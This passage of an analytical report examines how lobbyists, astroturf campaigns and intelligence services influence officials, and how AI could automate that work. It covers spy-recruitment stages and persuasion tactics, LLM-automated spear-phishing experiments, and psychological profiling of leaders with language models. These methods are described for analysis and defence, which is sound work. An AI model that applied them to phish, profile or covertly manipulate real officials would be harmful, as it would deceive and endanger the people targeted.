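Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant is closer to what lobbyists usually offer. The lobbyist might supply one hour of work for each hour the office spends on air quality. If the office keeps to its 20 hours, the issue gets 40. If the offer leads it to move another 10 hours from other issues to air quality, air quality gets 60 hours and everything else falls to 70. Other issues then get less of the legislator's attention, even though she has not changed her mind about anything.

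The theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially the most effective ones, such as committee leaders. It also explains why legislators welcome research groups that have no money for campaigns. Hall and Miler extend the idea to the oversight of government agencies, arguing that lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge an agency's decisions. A regulator may then receive a well-informed letter from a legislator whose office lacked the time and expertise to write it alone.

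Lobbyists' help may be accurate, and both sides may know what it is for, so it need not be manipulation. Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators can usually tell what a group wants from its testimony, reports and press releases, and that lying can ruin a lobbyist's career. Those protections are weaker against a new group with no record and no reputation to lose. An aide who shares such a group's stated aim may accept its draft bill and miss a clause that serves a different aim.

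More lobbying doesn't always produce a new law. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. On most of them, policy had not changed about four years later. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because well-funded groups often faced opponents with ample resources. Veto points, the stages at which a proposal can be blocked, also protect the status quo. If AI makes lobbying cheaper for everyone, much of the extra lobbying may cancel out, and the rest may favour those who want to block change.

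### What AI makes cheap, and what stays scarce

AI can already do much of the work in a legislative subsidy, such as summarising a long bill, comparing it with existing law and drafting an amendment or a speech. It can also monitor thousands of bills for the few that affect a client, which used to take a team of people.

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early test of AI lobbying. Nay gave GPT-3.5 summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of public companies. The model judged whether each bill was relevant to a company and explained its answer. For relevant bills, it also drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes. Most of the bills were irrelevant, and the model was only a few percentage points more accurate than always answering "irrelevant" would have been. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably do much better.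 Nay did not test whether legislators would act on the letters.

AI makes research cheaper, so a lobbyist can help many more offices for the same money. But each office can also use AI to do its own research, and may then need him less. Cheaper research could weaken large lobbying firms and help small groups that could never afford a research staff. A legislator's own time is still limited, though, so she must choose which causes to pursue, however quickly her staff can prepare the papers.

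Political intelligence is harder to automate. AI can track votes and public statements, but a lobbyist's count of likely supporters may depend on what a legislator told him privately that morning. Legislators share such information with lobbyists they trust, often after years of honest dealings. A chatbot can keep up a friendly correspondence for months, but that doesn't show a legislator that it will keep a confidence.

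A campaign can also cheaply simulate constituents by asking a language model to answer as a farmer or a pensioner in a particular district, then use the answers to test arguments before sending them. This is fairly harmless if the campaign treats the answers as guesses, but it becomes deceptive if the campaign presents the invented constituents as real people.

Access to legislators may become harder to get as AI makes messages easier to produce. A scheduler who receives ten times as many polite, well-argued requests can't offer ten times as many meetings. She may give more weight to signs that are harder to produce in bulk, such as a past donation or a call from a former colleague. If so, AI would increase the value of the money and connections that already help people get access, at least in offices that check who is asking.

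### AI-written mail from the public

Legislators' staff also have to judge what constituents think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) compared senior congressional aides' estimates of local opinion with estimates based on large public surveys, and found that the aides were often far off. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information tended to be less accurate, although offices choose which groups to listen to, so the groups may not have caused the errors. Staff who are unsure of local opinion have good reason to read constituents' mail, so a manipulator could use fake letters to mislead them.

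*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) reports an experiment on whether legislators could tell AI-written emails from human ones. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent more than 7,000 US state legislators about 35,000 emails on several policy issues, some written by people and others by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. This shows that most offices could not, or did not, filter out text from a model far weaker than today's. Because the experiment measured replies, which an office may send out of courtesy, it doesn't show whether the emails changed anyone's view of the public or of a bill.

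The best-documented recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in southern California. It had spent nearly two years on rules that, according to KFI AM 640's *20,000 AI-Written Emails Stopped A Law* (2026), would have put fees on gas-powered water heaters and furnaces to encourage a shift to electric ones. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules 7 to 5, after more than 20,000 opposing comments arrived.

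A Los Angeles Times investigation traced the comments through public records to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* says the consultant who hired CiviClick has ties to industry.

The number of comments had made the agency's staff suspicious. Its executive director had even received an email thanking him for his "opposition", according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or knew nothing of the message. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reported that nobody had established who funded the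 campaign or how many people's names it had used without consent. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported that state legislators also asked for an investigation in March 2026. An astroturf campaign poses as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

The false names are more serious than the use of AI, since residents may properly use software to write better letters. Three denials in a small sample show that some messages were probably unauthorised, but we can't reliably estimate what share of the 20,000 were without knowing how staff chose the sample and how many people answered. The AI's role is also unclear. KFI AM 640 reports that AI generated many of the comments, while Planning Magazine says only that a platform "may have helped generate" them.

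It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. One changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the result, so even a small effect could have mattered. But the members who voted no may have had other reasons, including the cost to households and pressure from people who had clearly written on their own behalf.

In the terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, putting a resident's name on an industry argument hides a bias that the board would otherwise allow for, and sending 20,000 copies makes the view look widely held. Checking a sample of names, as the agency's staff did, is a sensible defence, but only if the board hears the result before it votes. The arguments in the comments need a separate check, since who sent a claim about the price of an electric heater doesn't affect whether it is true.

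## How intelligence services cultivate officials

Most lobbyists say whom they work for, but an intelligence officer who befriends an official usually hides it. He also wants a lasting relationship in which the official will break the rules of her job for him, often at the risk of prison. Intelligence services have spent decades learning how to get people to do this, and some of their methods are now public.

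### From first notice to last contact

The CIA calls its method of recruiting spies the agent recruitment cycle. An agent is the person who agrees to spy, and a case officer is the professional who recruits and directs the agent. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Burkett divides the cycle into six stages.

Spotting means finding people who could supply what analysts or policymakers need. In the assessing stage, the officer checks whether a person has the right access and begins to study her motives and weaknesses. Developing is usually slower, as the officer builds a friendship and sees how she responds to small requests. In the recruiting stage, she agrees to work in secret. Handling covers her training, assignments and debriefings, and at the end the officer passes her to a colleague or breaks off contact.

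An intelligence officer's requests grow gradually. He might begin by agreeing with an official that their two countries need informal channels, then ask her for an internal telephone directory. The directory may have little value, but once she has shared it, he can present the next request as similar to the first.

### Why people agree to spy

Case officers remember the four traditional motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. Captured spies mention money most often. Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. Of those active in the first 32 years, 47% said they spied for money, compared with 74% of those exposed in the 1980s.

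Officials also spy for other reasons. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without a salary from Havana. An army officer passed over for promotion may want revenge and appreciation. CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do as little as they can.

Burkett thinks this list is no longer useful. It describes what might make a person vulnerable but doesn't explain how an officer turns that vulnerability into a commitment that lasts for years. It also encourages officers to look for flaws and to use money to control agents, which can make a committed agent feel like hired help. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans to support a wife and a mistress. But his case officer also reminded him strongly of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime.

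Burkett would rather train officers in six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in 1984:

| Principle | How a case officer uses it | What the target might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Helps with a visa or some other small problem | A favour she did not ask for |
| Authority | Hints at special powers, such as a budget for consultants | Status that she cannot check |
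| Scarcity | Says his superiors will soon end the relationship | A deadline with no clear reason |
| Commitment and consistency | Refers back to what she has already agreed or shared | Requests that grow by small steps |
| Liking | Finds shared interests and praises her | A new friend who seems to understand her unusually well |
| Social proof | Says that other partners have done the same | Colleagues or predecessors whom she cannot contact |

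Burkett says the principles rest on decades of experiments, but the experiments he describes involve ordinary requests, and he does not compare officers trained in the two methods. The two accounts are also compatible, since an officer could use flattery and favours on someone who needs money. The important difference for AI is that most of these tactics can work through written messages, whereas blackmail requires a secret to expose.

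### Stealing secrets and shaping policy

In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information about suspected double agents for $50,000. He intended to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him and told him that the KGB's one concern was his safety. Cherkashin said the KGB could protect Ames only if it knew which of its own people might tell the CIA about him.

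Ames wrote down the names of virtually all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. He spied until his arrest in 1994, for an estimated $2.7 million in total. The account of the conversation comes from Cherkashin's memoir, so it may exaggerate his skill. Still, it shows how an officer could present a request for more secrets as help to the source.

An agent of influence uses her position to advance a foreign power's aims while hiding the link. These cases are harder to prove because she does not have to steal anything, and much of what she does may look like ordinary politics. On 13 January 2022 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sent Parliament an alert about Christine Lee, a solicitor who had founded groups to encourage British Chinese people to take part in politics. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2024), which hears complaints against the intelligence services, MI5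 said in the alert that Lee was working covertly with the United Front Work Department, an arm of the Chinese Communist Party, and had arranged donations to politicians on behalf of foreign nationals.

Lee's law firm agreed in 2015 to employ a research team for Barry Gardiner, a Labour MP, and the arrangement lasted until 2020. Her son became Gardiner's diary manager in 2017. Gardiner said the security services had told him that the improper funding they had identified did not relate to his office. He also said they had no intelligence that Lee's son knew of or took part in her activity.

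Lee challenged the alert before a tribunal. She said the donations were meant to promote the rights of British Chinese people and build trade links, and her lawyers argued that MI5 had its facts wrong. The solicitors' regulator had investigated her firm and taken no further action. But the tribunal upheld the alert and called it "a proportionate response to the threat she posed", according to the BBC's *MI5 alert on alleged China agent upheld by judges*. The tribunal was reviewing MI5's decision to issue the alert, not trying Lee for a crime, and it heard some of the evidence in secret.

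Paying for an MP's researchers is much like the legislative subsidy that lobbyists provide. MI5 was concerned because she was allegedly acting for a hidden foreign party. The alert, as the judgment quotes it, describes an effort to build relationships with influential people so that British politics would be more favourable to the party's agenda. It does not name a vote or a policy that she changed.

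### Recruitment through job sites

MI5 issued another alert to Parliament on 18 November 2025, this time about professional networking sites. The UK Government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* says the alert named two online profiles of apparent headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officials. Firstpost reported that, according to the alert, such recruiters first offered freelance work writing "geopolitical reports" and were interested in "non-public" and "insider" insights from the start.

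One of the headhunters reportedly offered a former Conservative special adviser part-time work. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* says that parliamentary staff, economists, think-tank consultants and government officials were also targets. Many of these people are gatekeepers or know gatekeepers. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

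In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) reported in a joint bulletin, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, that Chinese military intelligence officers pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. The officers advertise for defence or foreign-policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the applicants' résumés by their likely access to sensitive information.

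The recruiter may next hold a virtual interview and ask about government contacts or military duties. The candidate writes a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's relations with another country. The recruiter then says that the client needs more privileged information, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. The recruit receives a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, often from the account of someone they have never met.

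A recruit may not realise whom she is working for. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) warns that by the time candidates become suspicious, they have often shared things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. In terms of the recruitment cycle, handling has begun before the target knows she is being recruited.

The United States, like China, looks for agents online. The CIA has made social media videos inviting disaffected Russians to contact it, and its first two campaigns drew more than 2.1 million views, according to RUSI's *Poking the Bear*. A CIA spokesperson called those campaigns extremely successful, but view counts don't measure how many people became useful agents.

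### What AI could take over

AI seems best suited to the early stages, which consist mostly of searching, reading and writing.

| Stage | What AI could take over | What the evidence shows | What still needs a person, a payment or a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Searching profiles and ranking résumés | Recruiters do rank résumés, but Five Eyes do not say that they use AI for it | Deciding which secrets or decisions matter |
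| Assessing | Compiling a profile and asking interview questions | In a 2024 trial, an AI tool found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets | Judging whether a candidate is working for the other side |
| Developing | Keeping up friendly correspondence with many people | AI can write persuasive messages, but experiments have not followed a friendship over years | Real favours, such as help with a visa |
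| Recruiting | Wording the request and choosing when to make it | The official warnings describe human recruiters | Money, and a promise that someone can keep |
| Handling | Setting assignments and checking reports for gaps | Online recruits already receive assignments and payment at a distance | Bank accounts, and protection if something goes wrong |
| Ending | Keeping the same persona when officers change | No public case | A new life abroad for an agent in danger |

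An AI persona's continuity could matter more than it seems. When a case officer moves to another post, the successor has to earn the agent's confidence again. An AI persona would not need to move, and it could remember every conversation for ten years, even as the officers supervising it changed.

Public evidence that services use AI in this kind of recruitment is thin. The Five Eyes bulletin doesn't mention AI. A researcher for the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien reported receiving a message in poor English from one of the two headhunters, according to Antena 3's *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*, a Romanian report citing the BBC. A language model could easily have corrected the English, so the sender probably didn't use one. But targets are more likely to notice and report clumsy messages, so better-written ones may be missing from the record.

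*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the American think tank SCSP, considers how Western intelligence services could use AI for persuasive dialogue, recognising emotions and running digital personas.

Personal meetings will probably remain important for the most valuable agents. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* describes how Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, prayed with a secretly religious agent in a country that did not allow religion. Praying together became an essential part of their relationship. A chatbot could discuss religion at any hour, but an agent who meets an officer in person can see that the officer is taking a risk too.

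Reaching more people also increases the chance of exposure, although a recruiter with a false profile may lose little if exposed. The Speaker of the House of Commons said in a letter quoted by SecurityWeek that MI5 issued its November alert because the activity was "targeted and widespread".

### AI-written targeted phishing

Instead of befriending an official, a spy service can try to break into her email. One common method is spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to its recipient, usually to get her to click a link or reveal a password. An intruder who reads a minister's correspondence learns whom she trusts and what worries her, which could make a later attempt to manipulate her more convincing.

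*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested automated spear phishing on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. Participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the researchers would track their clicks. The AI tool searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email using established persuasion techniques, including Cialdini's principles.

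| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates, but the trial's main models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

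A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. The researchers emailed staff at a German university as part of its security training. AI-personalised emails went to 3,310 people, and 10.0% clicked, compared with about 4% for generic phishing emails. An expert also used the same public information to write individual emails to 100 people, and 24.2% of those who received them clicked.

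This is probably better evidence about an ordinary workplace. Staff had received training material and a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, and had not volunteered for a study of emails. The researchers let the messages past the spam filter, which would raise the click rate. But they regard their result as a lower bound, because they used modest AI models that could run on their own machines and did not try to find the best possible attack.

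The expert took about seven minutes per email, while the AI emails cost about three cents each. At those rates, an attacker with 1,000 targets could expect about 100 clicks from $30 of AI emails, or about 240 from nearly 120 hours of an expert's work. AI's advantage is therefore greatest when there are many targets, such as all the aides in a parliament, whereas a spy service targeting one minister can easily spare an expert for minutes or even days.

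Czybik and colleagues also found that the one-third of targets with the most public information clicked only about half as often as the others, even though more data should have helped the attacker. When the model had more material, its profiles followed the source text less closely, which may have weakened the personalisation. This should not much reassure leaders, whose public records are unusually long, because better models may use such records well. Nobody has shown how ministers would respond. In an earlier study that Czybik and colleagues describe, Hazell generated emails for more than 600 British MPs but never sent them.

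AI can also help with defence. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, a filter that wrongly flags one in ten would still have a 15% chance of making no errors on them, and such a filter would be a serious nuisance in a busy private office.

BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the German study, recommends reducing the personal information that outsiders can link to an email address and including personalised messages in staff training. It also recommends assuming that attackers will eventually compromise some accounts and strengthening measures to limit the damage. Limiting the damage is the most useful advice for public officials, who can't hide their names, jobs and interests.

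### How far espionage is a precedent

The public record of espionage consists largely of people who were caught. This is true of all 104 Americans in Burkett's example, though some may have succeeded for years first. An agent of influence who was never discovered would not appear in such a study, and her work might look like an ordinary change of policy. Even a case that reaches the authorities may never be proved. Westminster Brief's *Official Secrets Act and Espionage* (2025) records the collapse of a British prosecution of two people on spying charges. Public cases therefore cannot establish how often recruitment succeeds.

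Recent British figures suggest that the authorities are busier. MI5's head said in 2025 that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35% in a year, according to the security minister's letter *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (Jarvis, 2026). But state threats also include violent plots, and the number of investigations depends partly on how hard MI5 looks.

Most known recruits supplied information. Ames, Popov and Montes are famous for what they told foreign governments, and the job-site recruiters ask for reports. These cases are relevant to AI because they show that patient outsiders can win the confidence of well-placed people, but they provide much less evidence that a foreign service can use that confidence to change a law or a budget. Information can still help someone influence policy later. The New Zealand service says that recruiters' requests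 can progress to insights on government decision-making, which could reveal whose advice a minister follows and which objections she takes seriously.

Fear of prison probably stops many officials from knowingly agreeing to spy, and much of Burkett's advice is about overcoming that fear. But a minister who relies on a slanted briefing may have no idea that anyone is influencing her, so fear of punishment would not make her more careful about what she reads.

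## Building a psychological profile of a leader from public data

Analysts who study a foreign president rarely get to meet him, so they rely on speeches, interviews and the recollections of people who know him. Assessing a leader's personality or beliefs in this way is called at-a-distance profiling. Governments use it to prepare for negotiations, and a manipulator could use it to decide whom to approach and what to say. AI has made profiles much cheaper to produce, but it is less clear that they are accurate or that they make a message more persuasive.

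### Hitler and Camp David

In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a study of Hitler. Langer and his colleagues read what others had written about Hitler and interviewed people who had known him. Their report judged suicide the most plausible of several ways his life might end, and he killed himself in April 1945.

One correct forecast, even a famous one, is weak evidence for a method. Historians have doubted Langer's claims about Hitler's sexual life, which rested on hearsay from Hitler's enemies. Nobody has shown that Langer's report changed an important Allied decision.

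There is better evidence that President Jimmy Carter used the profiles written for the Camp David summit. In September 1978 he hosted 13 days of peace talks there between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. Jerrold Post, the psychiatrist who founded the CIA unit that studied foreign leaders, wrote in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979) that Carter took with him a profile of each man and a third paper comparing them.

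Carter read the profiles before the summit, according to the Associated Press's *CIA declassifies documents on Egypt, Israel and Camp David Accords* (2013). When the CIA released 1,400 pages of intelligence about the talks, he said the documents had helped him prepare. But his remark was about all the documents, and the success of the talks doesn't prove the profiles were accurate.

Carter's memoir, *Keeping Faith*, describes a gesture on the last day of the Camp David talks that probably had little to do with psychological profiling. Begin had asked for signed photographs for his grandchildren, and Carter wrote each child's name on one. Begin was visibly moved, and soon afterwards he accepted a compromise over a letter on Jerusalem. But Carter had also changed the wording of the letter, so we can't tell how much the photographs mattered.

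Post told The GW Hatchet (2003) that almost all of his work was "behind classified doors" and that Camp David, which he considered the high point of his career, was one of the few personality studies he could discuss. Outsiders who know about this success therefore can't tell how many of his other studies failed.

### Leadership Trait Analysis

Langer and Post relied heavily on clinical judgement, which another analyst might not share. Margaret Hermann, an American political scientist, developed Leadership Trait Analysis to make profiling more repeatable. The analyst first collects at least 50 of the leader's interview answers, each at least 100 words long. Hermann prefers interviews to speeches because aides write most speeches. The answers should cover different years, subjects and audiences, so that a single crisis doesn't dominate the result.

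The analyst then looks for particular words and verbs and calculates a percentage for each of seven traits:

| Trait | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's control over events | Verbs in which the leader or the leader's group starts an action |
| Need for power | Verbs that describe attempts to control, influence or impress others |
| Conceptual complexity | Words such as "possibly" rather than "certainly" |
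| Self-confidence | "I" or "my" where the speaker starts something, claims authority or receives praise |
| Task focus | Words about plans and results rather than people's feelings |
| In-group bias | Favourable mentions of the leader's own group, its strength or its honour |
| Distrust of others | Mentions of outsiders that express doubt or suspicion |

The percentages mean little until the analyst compares them with those of other leaders. Suppose 60 of a minister's 100 relevant words are on the complex list. If leaders in the comparison group average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, her score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Analysts usually call a score high if it is more than one standard deviation above the average.

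Finally, the analyst interprets the traits together. Hermann expects a leader who scores higher on complexity than on self-confidence to be open to new information, and one with the opposite pattern to look for evidence that supports what he already thinks. This could help an honest adviser decide how to present a difficult issue, but it could also help a manipulator guess which leaders will not check a claim they like.

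### Operational code analysis

Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about politics rather than the leader's personality traits. Nathan Leites developed the idea around 1950 to study the Soviet leadership. In 1969 Alexander George reorganised it around ten questions, such as whether political life is basically one of harmony or conflict. Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young later worked out how to answer them by scoring verbs.

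For each verb, the coder records whether the actor is the speaker's own side ("self") or someone else ("other"). The coder then scores the action from −3 to +3. Punishing scores −3, threatening −2, opposing −1, supporting +1, promising +2 and rewarding +3. In "Our neighbours have promised aid", the actor is therefore "other" and the action scores +2.

The index of how friendly the leader thinks the world is uses only the verbs about others:

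index = cooperative share − hostile share

If 26 of 40 such verbs are cooperative and 14 are hostile, the index is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The index ranges from −1, where every action by others is hostile, to +1, where every one is cooperative, so this leader describes a moderately friendly world. The same calculation for "self" verbs shows whether she presents her own side as cooperative.

The index does not measure how strong the actions are. Suppose all 26 cooperative verbs express mild support, scoring +1 each, and all 14 hostile verbs describe punishment, scoring −3 each. The scores add up to 26 − 42 = −16. Dividing by the 40 verbs and by the maximum score of 3 gives an intensity index of about −0.13, so the same text looks friendly on the first index but slightly hostile on the second.

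Forty verbs are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of what the leader says, the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 would run from about 0 to 0.60. With 400 verbs and the same proportions, it would run from 0.21 to 0.39. The real uncertainty is larger because verbs in one speech tend to be about the same events. The index may also average two very different attitudes, such as warmth towards allies and hatred of a single rival.

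### From hand coding to language models

Hand coding was slow, and trained coders sometimes disagreed, so researchers turned to programs such as Profiler Plus. It identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence and applies fixed rules and word lists. It codes the same text the same way every time, but because its rules are fixed, it can miscode irony or an unusual phrase. Researchers also have to rewrite the rules for each language.

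A language model can read the whole passage, follow coding rules written in ordinary English and work in many languages. In an afternoon, an analyst could use one to score every interview a minister has given. But if the model recognises a famous speaker, her reputation may influence its coding. Removing names from the text helps, although a model may still recognise a well-known speech. Analysts should also compare a sample of the model's codes with those of trained human coders.

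Coding errors don't always cancel out. If a program randomly codes one verb in ten as its opposite, the leader's true index of 0.30 will come out as 0.24 on average. Coding more speeches would make the figure more stable but would not correct it.

### How accurate automated profiles are

Language models can often infer personal details from what people write online. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for details such as age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. People who had read the comments supplied most of the answers used for scoring, so those answers may share some of the models' mistakes. A minister's online biography already gives most of these details, and the results don't show that a model could work out what she fears or whom she trusts.

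Personality is harder to infer. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) compared models' personality estimates from Facebook posts with the users' own questionnaire answers and found an average correlation of 0.29. If a trait follows a bell curve, estimates that accurate put a person on the correct side of the average about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Newer models may do better, but a manipulator relying on such estimates would often misjudge the target.

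In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024), Cao and Kosinski asked GPT-4 to rate the personalities of 226 public figures. Its ratings had correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 with the average ratings of 600 people. Those people were judging celebrities and politicians by their reputations, and GPT-4 had been trained on text about the same reputations. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can reproduce the public's impression of a leader, but doesn't show that the impression is accurate.

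In *Measuring CEO personality*, Harrison and colleagues (2019) trained software to infer chief executives' personalities from their answers to financial analysts' questions, using observers' ratings of videos of the executives as the standard. An executive who can act confident on a call can probably act confident on video too, so the ratings may reflect the same act.

These tests lack ground truth, a reliable record of what the leader is really like, because few presidents take personality tests and publish the results. Researchers could instead use a profile to predict specific decisions and check the predictions later, since a description such as "proud but insecure" fits almost any decision after the event. Langer's forecast of Hitler's suicide was a test of this kind, which is partly why people remember it.

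### Ghostwriters and public personas

A minister's speech may reveal more about her speechwriter than about her. If the speechwriter uses a chatbot, some of the wording comes from neither of them, and ministers whose offices use the same chatbot could appear more alike than they are. Interviews are better evidence, but politicians rehearse their answers and adjust them to the audience. A leader who sounds hostile to a neighbouring country before an election may be flexible in private talks.

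Public statements can help predict policy, since leaders usually approve their speeches and may find it embarrassing to abandon a promise. Errors in a psychological profile based on those statements matter more to someone who wants to exploit a leader's private doubts or resentments. Rehearsed language gives leaders some protection, because an outsider can't easily tell which statements are sincere.

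### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who works at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of documents, almost entirely in Mandarin. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were. They appeared to come from GoLaxy, a Beijing data and AI company founded by a research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson later released the documents in *The GoLaxy Documents*, through an online archive at the university.

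In a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), the two researchers wrote that GoLaxy had put together data profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denied collecting data targeting US officials or building psychological profiling tools aimed at individuals.

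Accounts of the 117 differ. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* calls them sitting lawmakers, while The Record says they are all Republicans. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a dashboard with data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting seats. Someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of members, but the published accounts don't show whether this happened.

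The best description of what such profiles contain comes from Taiwan, where the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab found 170 detailed files on politicians. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the files list each politician's party, jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, along with a short biography. A parliamentary researcher could compile most of this from public sources, and none of it is a psychological assessment like those Post wrote.

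GoLaxy also planned to sort people in at least 50,000 news articles into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. This comes closer to profiling because it estimates their attitudes, but it wouldn't show why a swing politician was undecided or what might move her. Goldstein and Benson write in their essay that GoLaxy's systems mine social media to build "dynamic psychological profiles", but they don't say that the lawmakers' files contain such profiles. According to Raibar Press, a small outlet relaying the New York Times, the documents don't make clear how detailed the profiling is.

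Factual data about leaders can be useful to a manipulator even without a psychological profile. The Taipei Times reports that GoLaxy's database links parties, leaders and offices, so a user can find politicians who control choke points in Taiwan's political system. These links help identify the people whose choices are most likely to affect an outcome, which a personality score can't do.

Possessing files is also different from using them, and the evidence of use varies by place:

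| Place | What the documents or researchers describe | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Screening 180,000 Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 key people, then answering critics through fake profiles | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Taiwan | Tracking election debates and recommending bot networks to exploit party divisions | How far anyone carried out the recommendations, and with what effect |
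| United States | Collecting data on lawmakers and other public figures | Any use of the data to influence them |

GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four social media accounts to the company, partly because its engineers followed or befriended two of them. OODA Loop's *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare*, summarising the New York Times, says that GoLaxy had not mounted a campaign in the United States, although American spy agencies were watching for signs of one.

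Some of the documents seem to be sales material and call for extra caution. The Online Citizen says the description of GoLaxy's main propaganda system was apparently a pitch to senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes an industry of private Chinese firms that supply the state with tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. A firm in that market has good reason to exaggerate. Even so, GoLaxy admitted that it had trouble creating large numbers of convincing fake accounts without being detected.

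In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Goldstein says that the ability to tailor messages to an individual is new. But the researchers' essay acknowledges that the documents include no specific examples of the conversations GoLaxy's AI personas could supposedly hold. The documents are good evidence that someone wanted to know about these politicians, but they do much less to show that anyone could manipulate them.

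### Whether a profile makes a message more persuasive

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. Some experiments suggest it works. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personality traits, political views or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, people generally found messages that matched their profile more persuasive, though not for every trait or topic. Many of the measures were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which are easier to change than decisions.

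Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the person moved towards its side were about 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. However, the 81% figure compares an AI that has personal information with a human who doesn't, so it doesn't measure the effect of the information alone.

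Other experiments find little benefit from personalisation. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested GPT-4's messages on 8,587 people. Messages tailored to their demographic and political details were not significantly more persuasive than messages written for everyone. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) reports that later work by Hackenburg and colleagues on AI conversations similarly found that the amount of information mattered much more than personalisation.

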